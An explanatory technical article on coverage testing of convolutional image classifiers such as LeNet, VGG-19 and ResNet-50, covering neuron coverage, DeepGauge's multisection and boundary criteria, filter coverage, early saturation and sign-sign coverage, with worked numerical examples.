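# Testing the internal neurons of deep convolutional networks: coverage criteria, test generation and scale

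## What it means to test the inside of a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a program that assigns a label to an image by applying many layers of simple arithmetic to its pixels. Training on labelled examples sets the numbers, called weights, that this arithmetic uses. Developers normally test such a network from the outside, by running images with known labels through it and counting the correct answers. In coverage testing, a tool also logs the outputs of the network's internal units, called neurons, while the test images run. It then applies a rule, called a coverage criterion, to compute how much of the neurons' possible behaviour the images have exercised.

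Software engineers measured the coverage of ordinary programs long before *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks. A research field grew from that paper, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers. Testers use a coverage score to judge whether a test suite is adequate, to steer programs that generate new test images, and to choose which unlabelled images are worth labelling. Generating images this way assumes that a suite with broader coverage is more likely to uncover errors. Guo and colleagues list the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

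### From image to label

VGG-19, a network from 2014, makes a convenient example. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which the computer stores as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer slides 64 filters across that image. A filter is a small block of weights, here three pixels by three for each colour. At every position the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the corresponding weights, adds up the 27 products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For filter $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, the output, or activation, is

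$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_{k,c,u,v}\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is the grid of numbers for colour $c$, the $w$ are the filter's weights and $b_k$ is its constant.

The outputs of one filter at all positions form a feature map. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so one that reacts to vertical edges does so anywhere in the picture, and its feature map shows where those edges are. The second layer takes the 64 maps as its input, just as the first took the three colours, and produces 64 new ones. Five pooling layers, spread through the network, shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, so the side of a map falls from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7.

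As Simonyan and Zisserman point out in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, an output of two stacked three-by-three layers depends on a five-by-five patch of the input, and an output of three such layers on a seven-by-seven patch. Neurons deep in the network therefore depend on large areas of the input. Early layers tend to pick out edges and colours, and late ones noses, wheels or headlights, though nobody can assign every neuron such a meaning.

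In VGG-19, three fully connected layers follow the last pooling layer. Each neuron in these layers takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The first two layers have 4,096 neurons each, and the last has 1,000, one for each category. The softmax function turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities, and the most probable category is the label. A network's depth is the number of layers that have weights. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, so its depth is 19.

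### LeNet, VGG and ResNet

LeNet is a family of small networks that a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories developed between 1988 and 1998 to read handwritten characters. Coverage studies use the variants LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, trained on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. All three classify more than 98% of the test digits correctly.

VGG is named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford. Simonyan and Zisserman kept the filters small, varied the depth from 11 to 19 layers, and trained the networks on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 categories. The error fell as they added layers and levelled off at 19.

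Researchers then found that simply adding more layers could make a network less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The 34-layer network's highest-ranked label was wrong on 28.54% of validation images, against 27.94% for the 18-layer network. It also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting was not the explanation. The 34-layer network could in principle have copied the 18-layer one and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

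Their remedy was the skip connection, and a network with skip connections is a residual network, or ResNet. A block of two or three layers computes some function $F(x)$ of its input $x$, and the network then adds the input back:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

If a block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push $F$ towards zero. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, now well below the 27.88% of its 18-layer counterpart, and He and colleagues went on to train a 152-layer network. Coverage studies often use the 50-layer version, ResNet-50.

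Skip connections change what a recorded activation means. A neuron after the addition carries $x$ as well as $F(x)$, so it can be strongly active because of a pattern that earlier layers detected, even when its own block added almost nothing. This is not rare, since He and colleagues report that the functions their blocks learned generally have small responses.

### Code coverage, and why it fails here

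Testers cannot try every input, so they need a measure of how thorough a finite test suite is. For ordinary programs, that measure is code coverage. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage requires each decision to be tested both ways, so an "if" needs one test in which its condition is true and another in which it is false. For a decision that combines several conditions, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own.

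Suppose an aircraft should sound an alarm when its altitude is low *and* its landing gear is up, but the programmer typed "or" by mistake. Two tests can satisfy branch coverage, one with low altitude and the gear up and the other with high altitude and the gear down, and the faulty program passes both. MC/DC also requires a test in which only one of the conditions holds, and on that test the faulty program sounds the alarm when it shouldn't.

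Safety standards require such measures because tests cannot reveal a defect in code they never run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a bug that appears only when the input equals one particular hexadecimal number. If that number has 32 bits, a random input matches it about once in four billion tries. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites the European space-software standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires 100% statement coverage for software at two levels of criticality. Low coverage shows that part of a program is untested, but full coverage does not prove the program correct, since a line can work for the values in the tests and fail for others.

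A network's code has almost nothing of this kind to measure, because it consists of multiplications, additions and maxima, and every image runs through all of them. Everything a network learns during training is in its weights. A network trained to recognise pedestrians therefore has the same code as one with the same architecture and random weights, and a tool that measures line coverage would give both the same score on any test.

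Pei and colleagues measured the effect on 15 networks. For each network, ten randomly chosen test inputs executed 100% of the lines of Python code. For comparison, they computed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input. The table gives their results for the image classifiers. The last column is the coverage multiplied by the number of neurons, and is approximate because the percentages are rounded.

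| Network | Neurons | Line coverage | Neuron coverage | Neurons covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 52 | 100% | 32.7% | 17 |
| LeNet-4 | 148 | 100% | 33.1% | 49 |
| LeNet-5 | 268 | 100% | 25.7% | 69 |
| VGG-16 | 14,888 | 100% | 1.5% | 220 |
| VGG-19 | 16,168 | 100% | 1.1% | 180 |
| ResNet-50 | 94,059 | 100% | 0.3% | 280 |

The experiment shows that line coverage is not a useful measure here, because it reaches its maximum before testing has properly begun. For neuron coverage, Pei and colleagues counted a neuron only if its output exceeded 0.75. Where layers differed in their range of outputs, they first rescaled each layer so that its lowest output became 0 and its highest became 1. In a layer of several hundred neurons, few come that close to the strongest for any one image, so the 99.7% of ResNet-50's neurons left uncovered by ten images does not mean that 99.7% of what the network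 learned was untouched. The ten images covered about four times as many neurons in ResNet-50 as in LeNet-5, but a smaller percentage, because ResNet-50 has 350 times as many neurons.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that activations reflect something learned. Pei and colleagues ran 200 pairs of digit images through LeNet-5. On average, an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. The set of active neurons therefore depends on what is in the image, unlike the set of executed lines of code. This is a reason to examine neurons, but it does not show that a test suite that activates more of them finds more errors.

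### Two meanings of "neuron"

Counting neurons is straightforward in a fully connected layer, but there are two ways to count them in a convolutional layer. Each position in each feature map can count as a neuron, because it is the output of one small computation. The whole map can also count as one neuron, because a single filter produced it, and the tool then reduces the map to one number, such as its average. Papers do not always state which definition they use, and the totals differ enormously. The layer widths that Simonyan and Zisserman published are enough to calculate both totals for VGG-19.

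| Size of map | Convolutional layers | Feature maps | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 2 layers of 64 filters | 128 | 6,422,528 |
| 112 × 112 | 2 layers of 128 filters | 256 | 3,211,264 |
| 56 × 56 | 4 layers of 256 filters | 1,024 | 3,211,264 |
| 28 × 28 | 4 layers of 512 filters | 2,048 | 1,605,632 |
| 14 × 14 | 4 layers of 512 filters | 2,048 | 401,408 |
| Total | 16 layers | 5,504 | 14,852,096 |

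Ma and colleagues count 16,168 neurons in VGG-19, the same number Pei and colleagues reported a year earlier. This total treats each feature map as one neuron. It consists of 5,504 maps from the convolutional layers, 1,472 from the five pooling layers, and 9,192 neurons from the fully connected layers, including the 1,000 outputs. The same rule gives 14,888 for VGG-16, which has three fewer convolutional layers.

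ResNet-50's convolutions output 26,560 feature maps, counted from the layer table of He and colleagues. The published total of 94,059 neurons matches exactly if one counts those maps again after batch normalisation, a rescaling step that follows each convolution, and then adds 22,720 maps after the ReLUs, 15,104 after the additions of the skip connections, and 3,115 for pooling, the outputs and the three colour channels. One filter can therefore appear as three neurons, so the neuron counts of two networks are not directly comparable even when they come from the same tool.

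Whether a neuron means a feature map or a single position in a map also determines which layers dominate the score. The last eight convolutional layers of VGG-19 hold 74% of its convolutional neurons if each map counts as one, but under 14% if each position does. The first two layers alone hold 43% of the positions. A score over positions therefore mostly reflects edges and colours, while a score over maps mostly reflects parts of objects. The choice can also change which network counts as larger. ResNet-50 has nearly five times as many convolutional feature maps as VGG-19 but fewer positions (about 10.6 million), because it shrinks its maps earlier.

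Reducing a map to one number can also change whether a neuron counts as covered. For example, a small object might drive four positions in a 14-by-14 map to an activation of 5 and leave the other 192 at zero. With a threshold of 0.75, a tool that treats each position as a neuron counts four of the 196 as covered. A tool that averages the map gets 20/196, or about 0.10, and counts the map as uncovered. A tool that takes the maximum gets 5 and counts the whole map as covered.

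### What makes a score a coverage score

Not every number computed from activations measures coverage. The software-testing researchers Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt define a coverage criterion as a rule or set of rules that imposes specific requirements on a test set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) derive three properties from this definition in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

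- **Monotonicity.** Adding tests never lowers the score: if suite $X$ is part of suite $Y$, then $f(X) \le f(Y)$. A new test cannot undo what earlier tests exercised.
- **Order independence.** The same tests give the same score in whatever order they run.
- **A known maximum.** Without one, a tester cannot express the score as a percentage or tell when to stop.

A criterion that works by ticking items off a finite list has all three automatically. Call the items on the list test obligations, let $O$ be the set of them, and let $C(x)$ be the obligations that image $x$ meets. The score of a test suite $T$ is then

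$$\mathrm{cov}(T)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T} C(x)\right|}{|O|}$$

Adding tests to $T$ can enlarge the union but never shrink it. The order of the tests does not affect its members, and the union can never contain more than $O$ does.

Without such a list, a score can fall when tests are added, depend on the order of the tests, or have no maximum. Kim and colleagues consider a neuron whose score is the variance of its activations. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite exercises everything the smaller one did and more. Ignoring any test that would lower the score prevents this, but makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5, whereas if +10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and stays there. The score also has no maximum,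 because a more extreme activation always raises the variance.

This example targets Neural Coverage, a criterion that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. They argued that coverage of a network is not comparable with coverage of ordinary software, and that developers should just push the value as high as they can. Kim and colleagues accept that such a score can guide a program that generates tests, but they object, rightly, it seems, that developers cannot use it to decide whether testing is finished.

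The three properties are necessary but not sufficient, since line coverage of a network's Python code has all three and is worthless as a test of the network. A known maximum may also be unreachable, just as an ordinary program can contain statements that no input executes. When Pei and colleagues timed how long their tool took to reach 100% neuron coverage, they left out the fully connected layers because some neurons there were very hard to activate.

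### Oracles and faults

A test suite that activates every neuron still needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether each output is right. An oracle for a sorting program is easy to write, since anyone can check that a list is in order. Nobody can write such a check for whether a picture shows a cat, which is why people train networks to do the job. The usual oracle for images is a human label, which a newly generated test image doesn't have. Guo and colleagues describe the labels needed for testing as costly and labour-intensive to obtain.

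Researchers have two common ways around this. One is to change an existing image, the seed, so slightly that its label must still hold. For example, Pei and colleagues show a driving network that steers left on a street scene but steers right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. This method depends on the change being harmless. If a generator alters an image too much, the "errors" it produces are not real errors. The other way is to run the same image through several networks that perform the same task and look for disagreement. This needs at least two networks, misses any mistake they all share, and doesn't identify which network is wrong. To label their generated images, Pei and colleagues took a majority vote, assuming that the majority is more likely to be correct.

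Even with a perfect oracle, it is not obvious what a test has found when an output is wrong. Software engineers call a defect in the program a fault and the wrong behaviour it causes a failure. But the literature on networks uses "fault", "defect" and "bug" for several different things.

A "defect" in a convolutional network often just means an image that the network misclassifies. The 34-layer ResNet with an error of 25.03% misclassifies about 12,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but it would be unreasonable to count each one as a separate defect, since some images are ambiguous and no classifier is perfect. "Error-revealing input" is a more neutral term for a misclassified image.

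In other studies the errors are adversarial examples, images deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Ma and colleagues generated them with four attack methods and treated them as evidence of defects. Such errors are easy to produce in bulk, but they are an unusual sample because attacks search for inputs that normal use may never produce. A criterion that responds to adversarial examples therefore might not respond to errors on ordinary photographs.

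Starting from 2,000 seeds, Pei and colleagues found 1,996 images on which ResNet-50 and the two VGG networks disagreed, and 827 in the corresponding run for LeNet-5. They warn against giving such totals much weight, because small changes to one error-revealing image can produce arbitrarily many others with the same root cause.

The faults most like ordinary software bugs are mistakes in how a network was built or trained. Ma and colleagues name incorrect or incomplete training data and a badly specified training procedure. Coding mistakes, such as swapping two colour channels before the image reaches the first layer, also count. These faults have a specific source that a developer can repair. Pei and colleagues deliberately introduced one by relabelling 30% of the nines in the MNIST training set as ones. They trained one LeNet-5 on the corrupted data and another on the clean data. Then they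 generated images that the clean network read as 9 and the corrupted one as 1, and searched the training set for the examples most similar to those images. The search found 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. It required a network trained on clean data for comparison, which a developer with a real labelling problem would not have.

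## Criteria that count single neurons and filters

The simplest way to list test obligations is to set the same requirement for each neuron in a network. Neuron coverage requires only that some test activates the neuron. Ma and colleagues replaced this with several finer requirements based on each neuron's outputs on the training images, and later researchers wrote similar rules for whole filters.

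### Neuron coverage

Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $a_n(x)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on image $x$, and $t$ a threshold that the tester chooses. The neuron coverage of a test suite $T$ is

$$\mathrm{NC}_t(T)=\frac{\left|\{\,n\in N : a_n(x)>t \text{ for at least one } x\in T\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

Pei and colleagues print this formula with "for all $x$" instead of "for at least one". This is evidently a mistake, because the score would then fall as tests were added. In their text, they count a neuron as covered once one input activates it, as does *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022).

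*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as an adaptation of statement coverage, with neurons in place of statements. The assumption is that a fault can go undetected if it involves a neuron that no test has activated, just as it can in a line of code that no test has run. Pei and colleagues argue that a neuron with a low output has little influence on later layers, and none when its output is zero. They also argue that different neurons tend to respond to different features, so activating more neurons should test more of what the network has learned.

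To illustrate this, they imagine a network that tells cars from faces and has neurons for "nose" and "red". Few ordinary photographs make both strongly active, so testers might never notice that the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. The example is a good argument for thorough testing but a weaker one for neuron coverage, because a photograph of a face, which activates "nose", and one of a red car, which activates "red", cover both neurons without revealing the mistake.

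A threshold of 0 suits ReLU neurons because it separates neurons with a positive output from those that output 0. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that neuron coverage is designed primarily for ReLU networks but is easy to adapt. It must be adapted for the sigmoid, an older activation function whose output is always between 0 and 1, because any image would cover every sigmoid neuron at a threshold of 0.

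Higher thresholds call for the rescaling that Pei and colleagues applied to each layer. If $a_{\min}(x)$ and $a_{\max}(x)$ are the lowest and highest outputs in the neuron's layer for image $x$, the rescaled activation is

$$\tilde a_n(x)=\frac{a_n(x)-a_{\min}(x)}{a_{\max}(x)-a_{\min}(x)}$$

Ma and colleagues object that the minimum and maximum used for rescaling change from image to image. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 for each of two images, and the lowest output in its layer is 0 both times. If the highest is 4 for one image and 10 for the other, the rescaled activations are 0.5 and 0.2, so the neuron exceeds a threshold of 0.3 only for the first image, even though its output is the same for both. Rescaling also gives the neuron with the highest output in a fully connected layer a 1 for every image, even if the whole layer barely responded.

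They also object to using one threshold for all neurons. Some neurons have a high average output that varies little, while others have a low average output that varies a lot. If a neuron's outputs always lie between 2 and 3, every image covers it at a threshold of 0.5, and if they always lie between 0 and 0.3, no image does. In both cases, the score is of little use for judging the tests.

### Usual and extreme activations

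DeepGauge, a set of criteria by Ma and colleagues, addresses this problem by giving each neuron its own scale. Before testing, a profiling step runs the training images through the network and records each neuron's lowest output $\ell_n$ and highest output $h_n$. The interval from $\ell_n$ to $h_n$ is the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it is the corner-case region.

For *k-multisection neuron coverage*, the tool divides the major function region into $k$ sections of equal width, $S_1^n$ to $S_k^n$, and counts the sections that at least one test reaches:

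$$\mathrm{KMNC}_k(T)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}\left|\{\,i : a_n(x)\in S_i^n \text{ for some } x\in T\,\}\right|}{k\,|N|}$$

For the corner cases, let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test drives above $h_n$, and $L$ the set that some test drives below $\ell_n$. *Neuron boundary coverage* counts both ends, and *strong neuron activation coverage* only the upper one:

$$\mathrm{NBC}(T)=\frac{|U|+|L|}{2\,|N|}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T)=\frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

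Suppose a neuron's outputs on the training images ranged from 0 to 10 and $k$ is 5, so each section is 2 wide. Four tests produce activations of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12.

| Criterion | What the tests reach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5, no rescaling | The neuron, from the first test on | 1 of 1 |
| 5-multisection coverage | 0–2 (by 1) and 2–4 (by 3 and 3.5) | 2 of 5 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Above 10 (by 12) | 1 of 2 |
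| Strong neuron activation coverage | Above 10 (by 12) | 1 of 1 |

Two of the four scores are perfect, although no test produced an activation between 4 and 10. If the network goes wrong when this neuron's output is around 7, the tests will miss it, and only the multisection score reflects the gap. The boundary score is 1 of 2 because no test went below the lower boundary. If this is a ReLU neuron, no image can do so, because its output is never less than 0. Ma and colleagues suggest this is why strong activation coverage was usually higher than boundary coverage in their experiments.

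The case for testing both regions rests on the idea that different ranges of a neuron's output correspond to different behaviours of the network, so tests spread over many ranges should expose more kinds of defect than the same number of tests crowded into one. Ordinary test images resemble the training images, so they mostly produce outputs within the usual range. A tester who relies on them alone leaves the extremes almost untested, and the network may be wrong there too because training did not cover them. Strong activation coverage was also motivated by research on interpreting networks, which had suggested that unusually active neurons carry useful information about what a network has learned.

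I find the argument for the usual range easier to accept than the argument for the extremes.

An output above the training maximum is unusual but not necessarily wrong. The criterion also scores extremes coarsely, because everything above $h_n$ is a single obligation. In the example, a test that produced 10.1 would have counted as much as the one that produced 12. Extreme activations may also require larger changes to the image, which make it harder to be sure that the original label still holds. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) generated tests for VGG-16 that pushed activations past their training maximum. The misclassified images among them differed much more from their originals than those the same group had found with a criterion that doesn't require such activations.

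### The most active neurons in a layer

DeepGauge also includes two criteria that depend on how a neuron ranks within its layer. Let $\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)$ be the $k$ neurons with the highest outputs in layer $i$ for image $x$, in a network of $l$ layers. *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that have been among the top $k$ of their layer at least once:

$$\mathrm{TKNC}_k(T)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{i=1}^{l}\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

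*Top-k neuron patterns* is a count of the different combinations that occur across all the layers:

$$\mathrm{TKNP}_k(T)=\left|\{(\mathrm{top}_k(x,1),\dots,\mathrm{top}_k(x,l)) : x\in T\}\right|$$

To see how these work, put the neuron from the earlier example, now A, in a layer with two others.

| Test | A | B | C | Top 1 | Top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | B | A, B |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | B | A, B |
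| 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | A | A, C |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 3 | A | A, B |

Top-1 coverage is 2 of 3 neurons because C never has the highest output, while top-2 coverage is complete. The layer has two patterns whether $k$ is 1 or 2. Only the rank of an output matters, so C is in the top two with an output of 2 in test 3 but not with an output of 3 in test 4.

Ma and colleagues reason that neurons in the same layer often play similar roles, so the most active ones indicate what the layer is mainly doing. On this view, if a neuron is never among the most active in its layer, the test suite has left part of the network's main function untested. If the output layer is included, its top-1 coverage is the share of labels that the network has predicted at least once.

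Patterns do record combinations, so they could distinguish the clown from the face and the car, but there are too many possible patterns. With $k=1$ and each feature map counted as one neuron, the 16 convolutional layers of VGG-19 alone allow $2^{130}$ patterns, or about $10^{39}$. Almost every photograph therefore produces its own pattern, and the number of patterns is close to the number of images. The 5,000 ImageNet images that Ma and colleagues used produced 4,999 patterns on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

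### Filter coverage

Filter coverage, which dates from 2021, takes the filter as its unit. As Guo and colleagues describe it, a filter is active for an image if more than half the positions in its feature map are positive, and a suite covers the filter if at least one image activates it. For a set of filters $F$, where filter $f$ produces a map of $H_f$ by $W_f$ positions and $p_f(x)$ of them are positive for image $x$,

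$$\mathrm{FC}(T)=\frac{\left|\{\,f\in F : p_f(x)>\tfrac{1}{2}H_fW_f \text{ for some } x\in T\,\}\right|}{|F|}$$

The rule suits filters that respond to something widespread, such as sky or grass. In a 14-by-14 map, a filter counts as covered only if its output is positive in at least 99 positions. A filter that responds to a small object at only four positions therefore stays uncovered, however high those four outputs are, while a filter with an output of 0.01 at 100 positions is covered, though it has hardly responded. If faults concern small objects, a tester could reach high filter coverage without exercising the filters that respond to those objects, or could exercise them repeatedly without raising the score.

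Plain neuron coverage is still in use, with a different way of reducing a feature map to one number. The test generator in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the largest absolute value in each channel with a threshold. Because it ignores the sign, an output of −5 recorded before the ReLU counts as much as +5, although the ReLU would pass the −5 to later layers as zero.

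### Early saturation of neuron coverage

A criterion is of little use if almost any test suite satisfies it. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, report that 25 random test inputs bring neuron coverage close to 100%, in an experiment they credit to Sun and colleagues. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) also credits Sun's group, and describes the network only as an MNIST classifier.

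The finding probably does not concern a convolutional network. The MNIST networks in the paper by Sun and colleagues are fully connected, with 152 to 378 hidden neurons. Sun and colleagues count a neuron as activated when its weighted sum is not negative, which amounts to a threshold of 0. They say only that a few inputs from the training data can achieve full coverage.

Sekhon and Fleming ran the code of Pei and colleagues on LeNet-1, a convolutional network, with a threshold of 0. Two inputs were enough for 100% neuron coverage because most inputs activated all the neurons. Long after coverage was complete, they were still finding inputs on which the LeNets disagreed.

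The same paper reports that ten random inputs cover an average of 30.5% of the neurons in the three LeNets, also at a stated threshold of 0. That threshold is probably wrong, because 30.5% is hard to reconcile with full coverage from two inputs and is exactly the average of the three LeNet figures that Pei and colleagues published for a threshold of 0.75.

Low thresholds lead to early saturation because they let each neuron activate on more images. If a neuron activates on a fraction $p$ of images, the chance that none of $n$ randomly chosen images activates it is $(1-p)^n$. For $n=25$, this is about 1 in 7,500 when $p$ is 30%, 7% when $p$ is 10%, and 78% when $p$ is 1%. Twenty-five images therefore cover nearly all neurons unless many of them activate rarely. Treating a feature map as one neuron raises $p$ further. If a tool averages the map after the ReLU, a single positive position lifts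 the average above 0.

Raising the threshold delays saturation but makes a low score hard to interpret. Pei and colleagues reported that, at a threshold of 0.75, the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered 83.6% of LeNet-5's neurons, 76.4% of LeNet-4's and 57.7% of LeNet-1's. In LeNet-1, no digit in the set covered 22 of the 52 neurons. Unusual digits might activate these neurons, or perhaps nothing that looks like a digit can, so a tester cannot tell from the 57.7% score whether testing is incomplete or has gone as far as it can.

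### The ceiling on multisection coverage

Multisection coverage rarely saturates early, but its maximum depends on the number of tests. Each test gives a neuron one activation, which falls into one section at most. A suite of $n$ tests therefore reaches at most $n$ of a neuron's $k$ sections:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}_k(T)\le \min\left(1,\frac{n}{k}\right)$$

In the example, no four tests could have scored more than 4 of 5. Ma and colleagues used $k=1{,}000$ and $k=10{,}000$, with 10,000 test images for MNIST and 5,000 for ImageNet. With $k=10{,}000$, the ceiling was 100% for the LeNets but only 50% for VGG-19 and ResNet-50, so the 22.8% reported for ResNet-50 is out of a possible 50%. Differences in coverage between the small and large networks at this setting therefore partly reflect the sizes of the two test suites. Adding another 5,000 images would double the ceiling for the large networks, regardless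 of what the images showed.

Even the ceiling is optimistic, because it requires every test to land in a different section. If activations were spread evenly at random over the range, the expected coverage would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

With $k=10{,}000$, that comes to about 39% for 5,000 images and 63% for 10,000. Real activations are spread unevenly. If a ReLU neuron is inactive on 70% of images, those images all fall in the section containing 0, and only the other 30% can reach the remaining sections.

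### How k and the training data change the score

Changing $k$ changes the score even when the tests stay the same. In the four-test example, multisection coverage is 50% for $k=2$, 40% for $k=5$, 20% for $k=10$ and 15% for $k=20$, if a value on a boundary belongs to the section above it. A larger $k$ can separate activations that a smaller one puts in the same section, such as 3 and 3.5, but it also creates more sections to fill. There is no natural choice of $k$, because nobody knows how far apart two activations must be to represent different behaviour. Ma and colleagues left the best choice of such settings to future work. For top-k coverage, by contrast, a larger $k$ can raise the score but never lower it, because more neurons qualify for each image.

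The profiling data matter just as much, because the two most extreme training images set the range. If one damaged training image had driven the example neuron to 100, the five sections would be 20 wide, and all four tests would fall into the lowest one. Multisection coverage would drop from 2 of 5 to 1 of 5, and both corner-case scores to zero, although neither the network nor the tests had changed. Neuron coverage would stay at 1 of 1, since it does not use the training data.

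The number of training images has an effect too. Suppose a tester profiles a neuron on $m$ training images and then runs $n$ test images from the same source. If there are no ties, each of the $m+n$ images is equally likely to produce the highest activation, so the chance that a test image exceeds the training maximum is

$$\frac{n}{m+n}$$

MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, so one image in seven is a test image. Ordinary digits should therefore give a strong activation coverage of about 14%, and profiling on only 10,000 training images would raise that to 50%. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9% on LeNet-5, but 38.5% on LeNet-1. On the ImageNet networks they measured between 4% and 5%, where the same calculation gives less than 0.4%. So the calculation is only a baseline, but it shows that an ordinary image can push a neuron into its "corner-case region".

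Ma and colleagues also tried stricter limits, moving each bound outwards by half or one standard deviation of the neuron's outputs. If the standard deviation in the example were 3, moving the upper bound by one standard deviation would raise it from 10 to 13, and the activation of 12 would no longer count as extreme. It would not count towards multisection coverage either, because the sections still end at 10.

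### Selecting or weighting neurons

All these criteria give every neuron the same weight, whether or not it affects the network's decisions, but several newer ones do not. Guo and colleagues describe CriticalFuzz, from 2024, in which a neuron is critical if it is highly active on a large share of the training images, and class-critical if it responds strongly to images of a particular class. The tester then measures the suite's coverage of these neurons. The class-based version would reveal that a suite lacks images of some class, but it does not apply to a network without classes, such as one that outputs a steering angle.

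Selecting neurons by how often they are active may bring early saturation back, because it removes the rarely active neurons, which were the hard ones to cover. If activating a critical neuron is enough to cover it, a neuron that is active on 60% of images has only a 1% chance of remaining uncovered after five random tests.

Themis, also from 2024, measures a neuron's sensitivity as the absolute difference between its activation on an original image and on a slightly altered copy. It samples neurons whose sensitivity varies widely and estimates the distribution of that sensitivity. Its coverage score is the share of sampled neurons for which the estimate has stabilized. Covering a neuron therefore takes enough tests to show how it reacts to small changes, rather than a single strong activation. The assumption is that faults lie where small changes to an image have large and uneven effects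 inside the network.

Neuron Activation Coverage, a third proposal from 2024, is based on how often each state of a neuron occurs on ordinary data. It gives priority to testing rare states, on the premise that they are more likely to accompany errors when the network processes unfamiliar images. CriticalFuzz instead directs testers towards neurons that are active all the time. The two criteria may be suited to finding different faults, but a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between them, and their definitions alone are not enough to decide which to use.

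## Criteria that relate neurons to one another

A neuron in a later layer adds up the weighted outputs of many earlier neurons, so its output depends on how they combine. In the imagined network that tells cars from faces, suppose that a later neuron adds the outputs of "nose" and "red", subtracts 2 and applies the ReLU. An ordinary face produces outputs of 1.5 and 0, and a red car 0 and 1.5. Both give −0.5 before the ReLU, so the later neuron stays at zero. The clown produces 1.5 and 1.5, so the later neuron outputs 1. If the tests included only the face and the car, neuron coverage would show that the later neuron had not been activated. But a close-up of a face that drove "nose" to 3 would activate it without any red. The face, the car and the close-up would then cover all three neurons, although "nose" and "red" had never been active together.

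Sekhon and Fleming conclude that a criterion must capture the effect of each neuron on the next layer and the combinations of neurons within a layer. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) likewise argues for modelling the entanglement of neurons instead of analysing each one individually. Researchers have since turned many such relations into test obligations, some of which require the weights as well as the activations.

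### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

In the aircraft example, the conditions were low altitude and raised landing gear, and the decision was whether to sound the alarm. Sun and colleagues applied this scheme to networks by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer that feed it as its conditions. They objected that earlier criteria ignored the causal link between layers, and argued that tests should exercise the effect of simple features on more complex ones as well as the presence of each feature.

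A test obligation is a pair made up of a condition neuron $c$ and a decision neuron $d$ in the next layer, and it takes two images to meet it. Let $u_n(x)$ be the weighted sum of neuron $n$ for image $x$, before the ReLU. For *sign-sign coverage*, images $x$ and $x'$ cover the pair $(c,d)$ if

$$\begin{aligned}&\operatorname{sign}u_c(x)\neq\operatorname{sign}u_c(x'),\qquad \operatorname{sign}u_d(x)\neq\operatorname{sign}u_d(x'),\\ &\operatorname{sign}u_m(x)=\operatorname{sign}u_m(x')\ \text{ for every other neuron } m \text{ in the layer of } c\end{aligned}$$

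The score is the share of pairs that some two tests in the suite cover. It needs only the activations, recorded before the ReLU.

As an example, take a network with two inputs and three neurons:

$$u_1=x_1-x_2,\qquad u_2=x_2,\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2)-2$$

The input (3, 1) gives $u_1=2$, $u_2=1$ and $v=1$. The input (1, 1.5) gives $u_1=-0.5$, $u_2=1.5$ and $v=-0.5$. The signs of $u_1$ and $v$ change but the sign of $u_2$ does not, so these two inputs cover the pair $(u_1,v)$.

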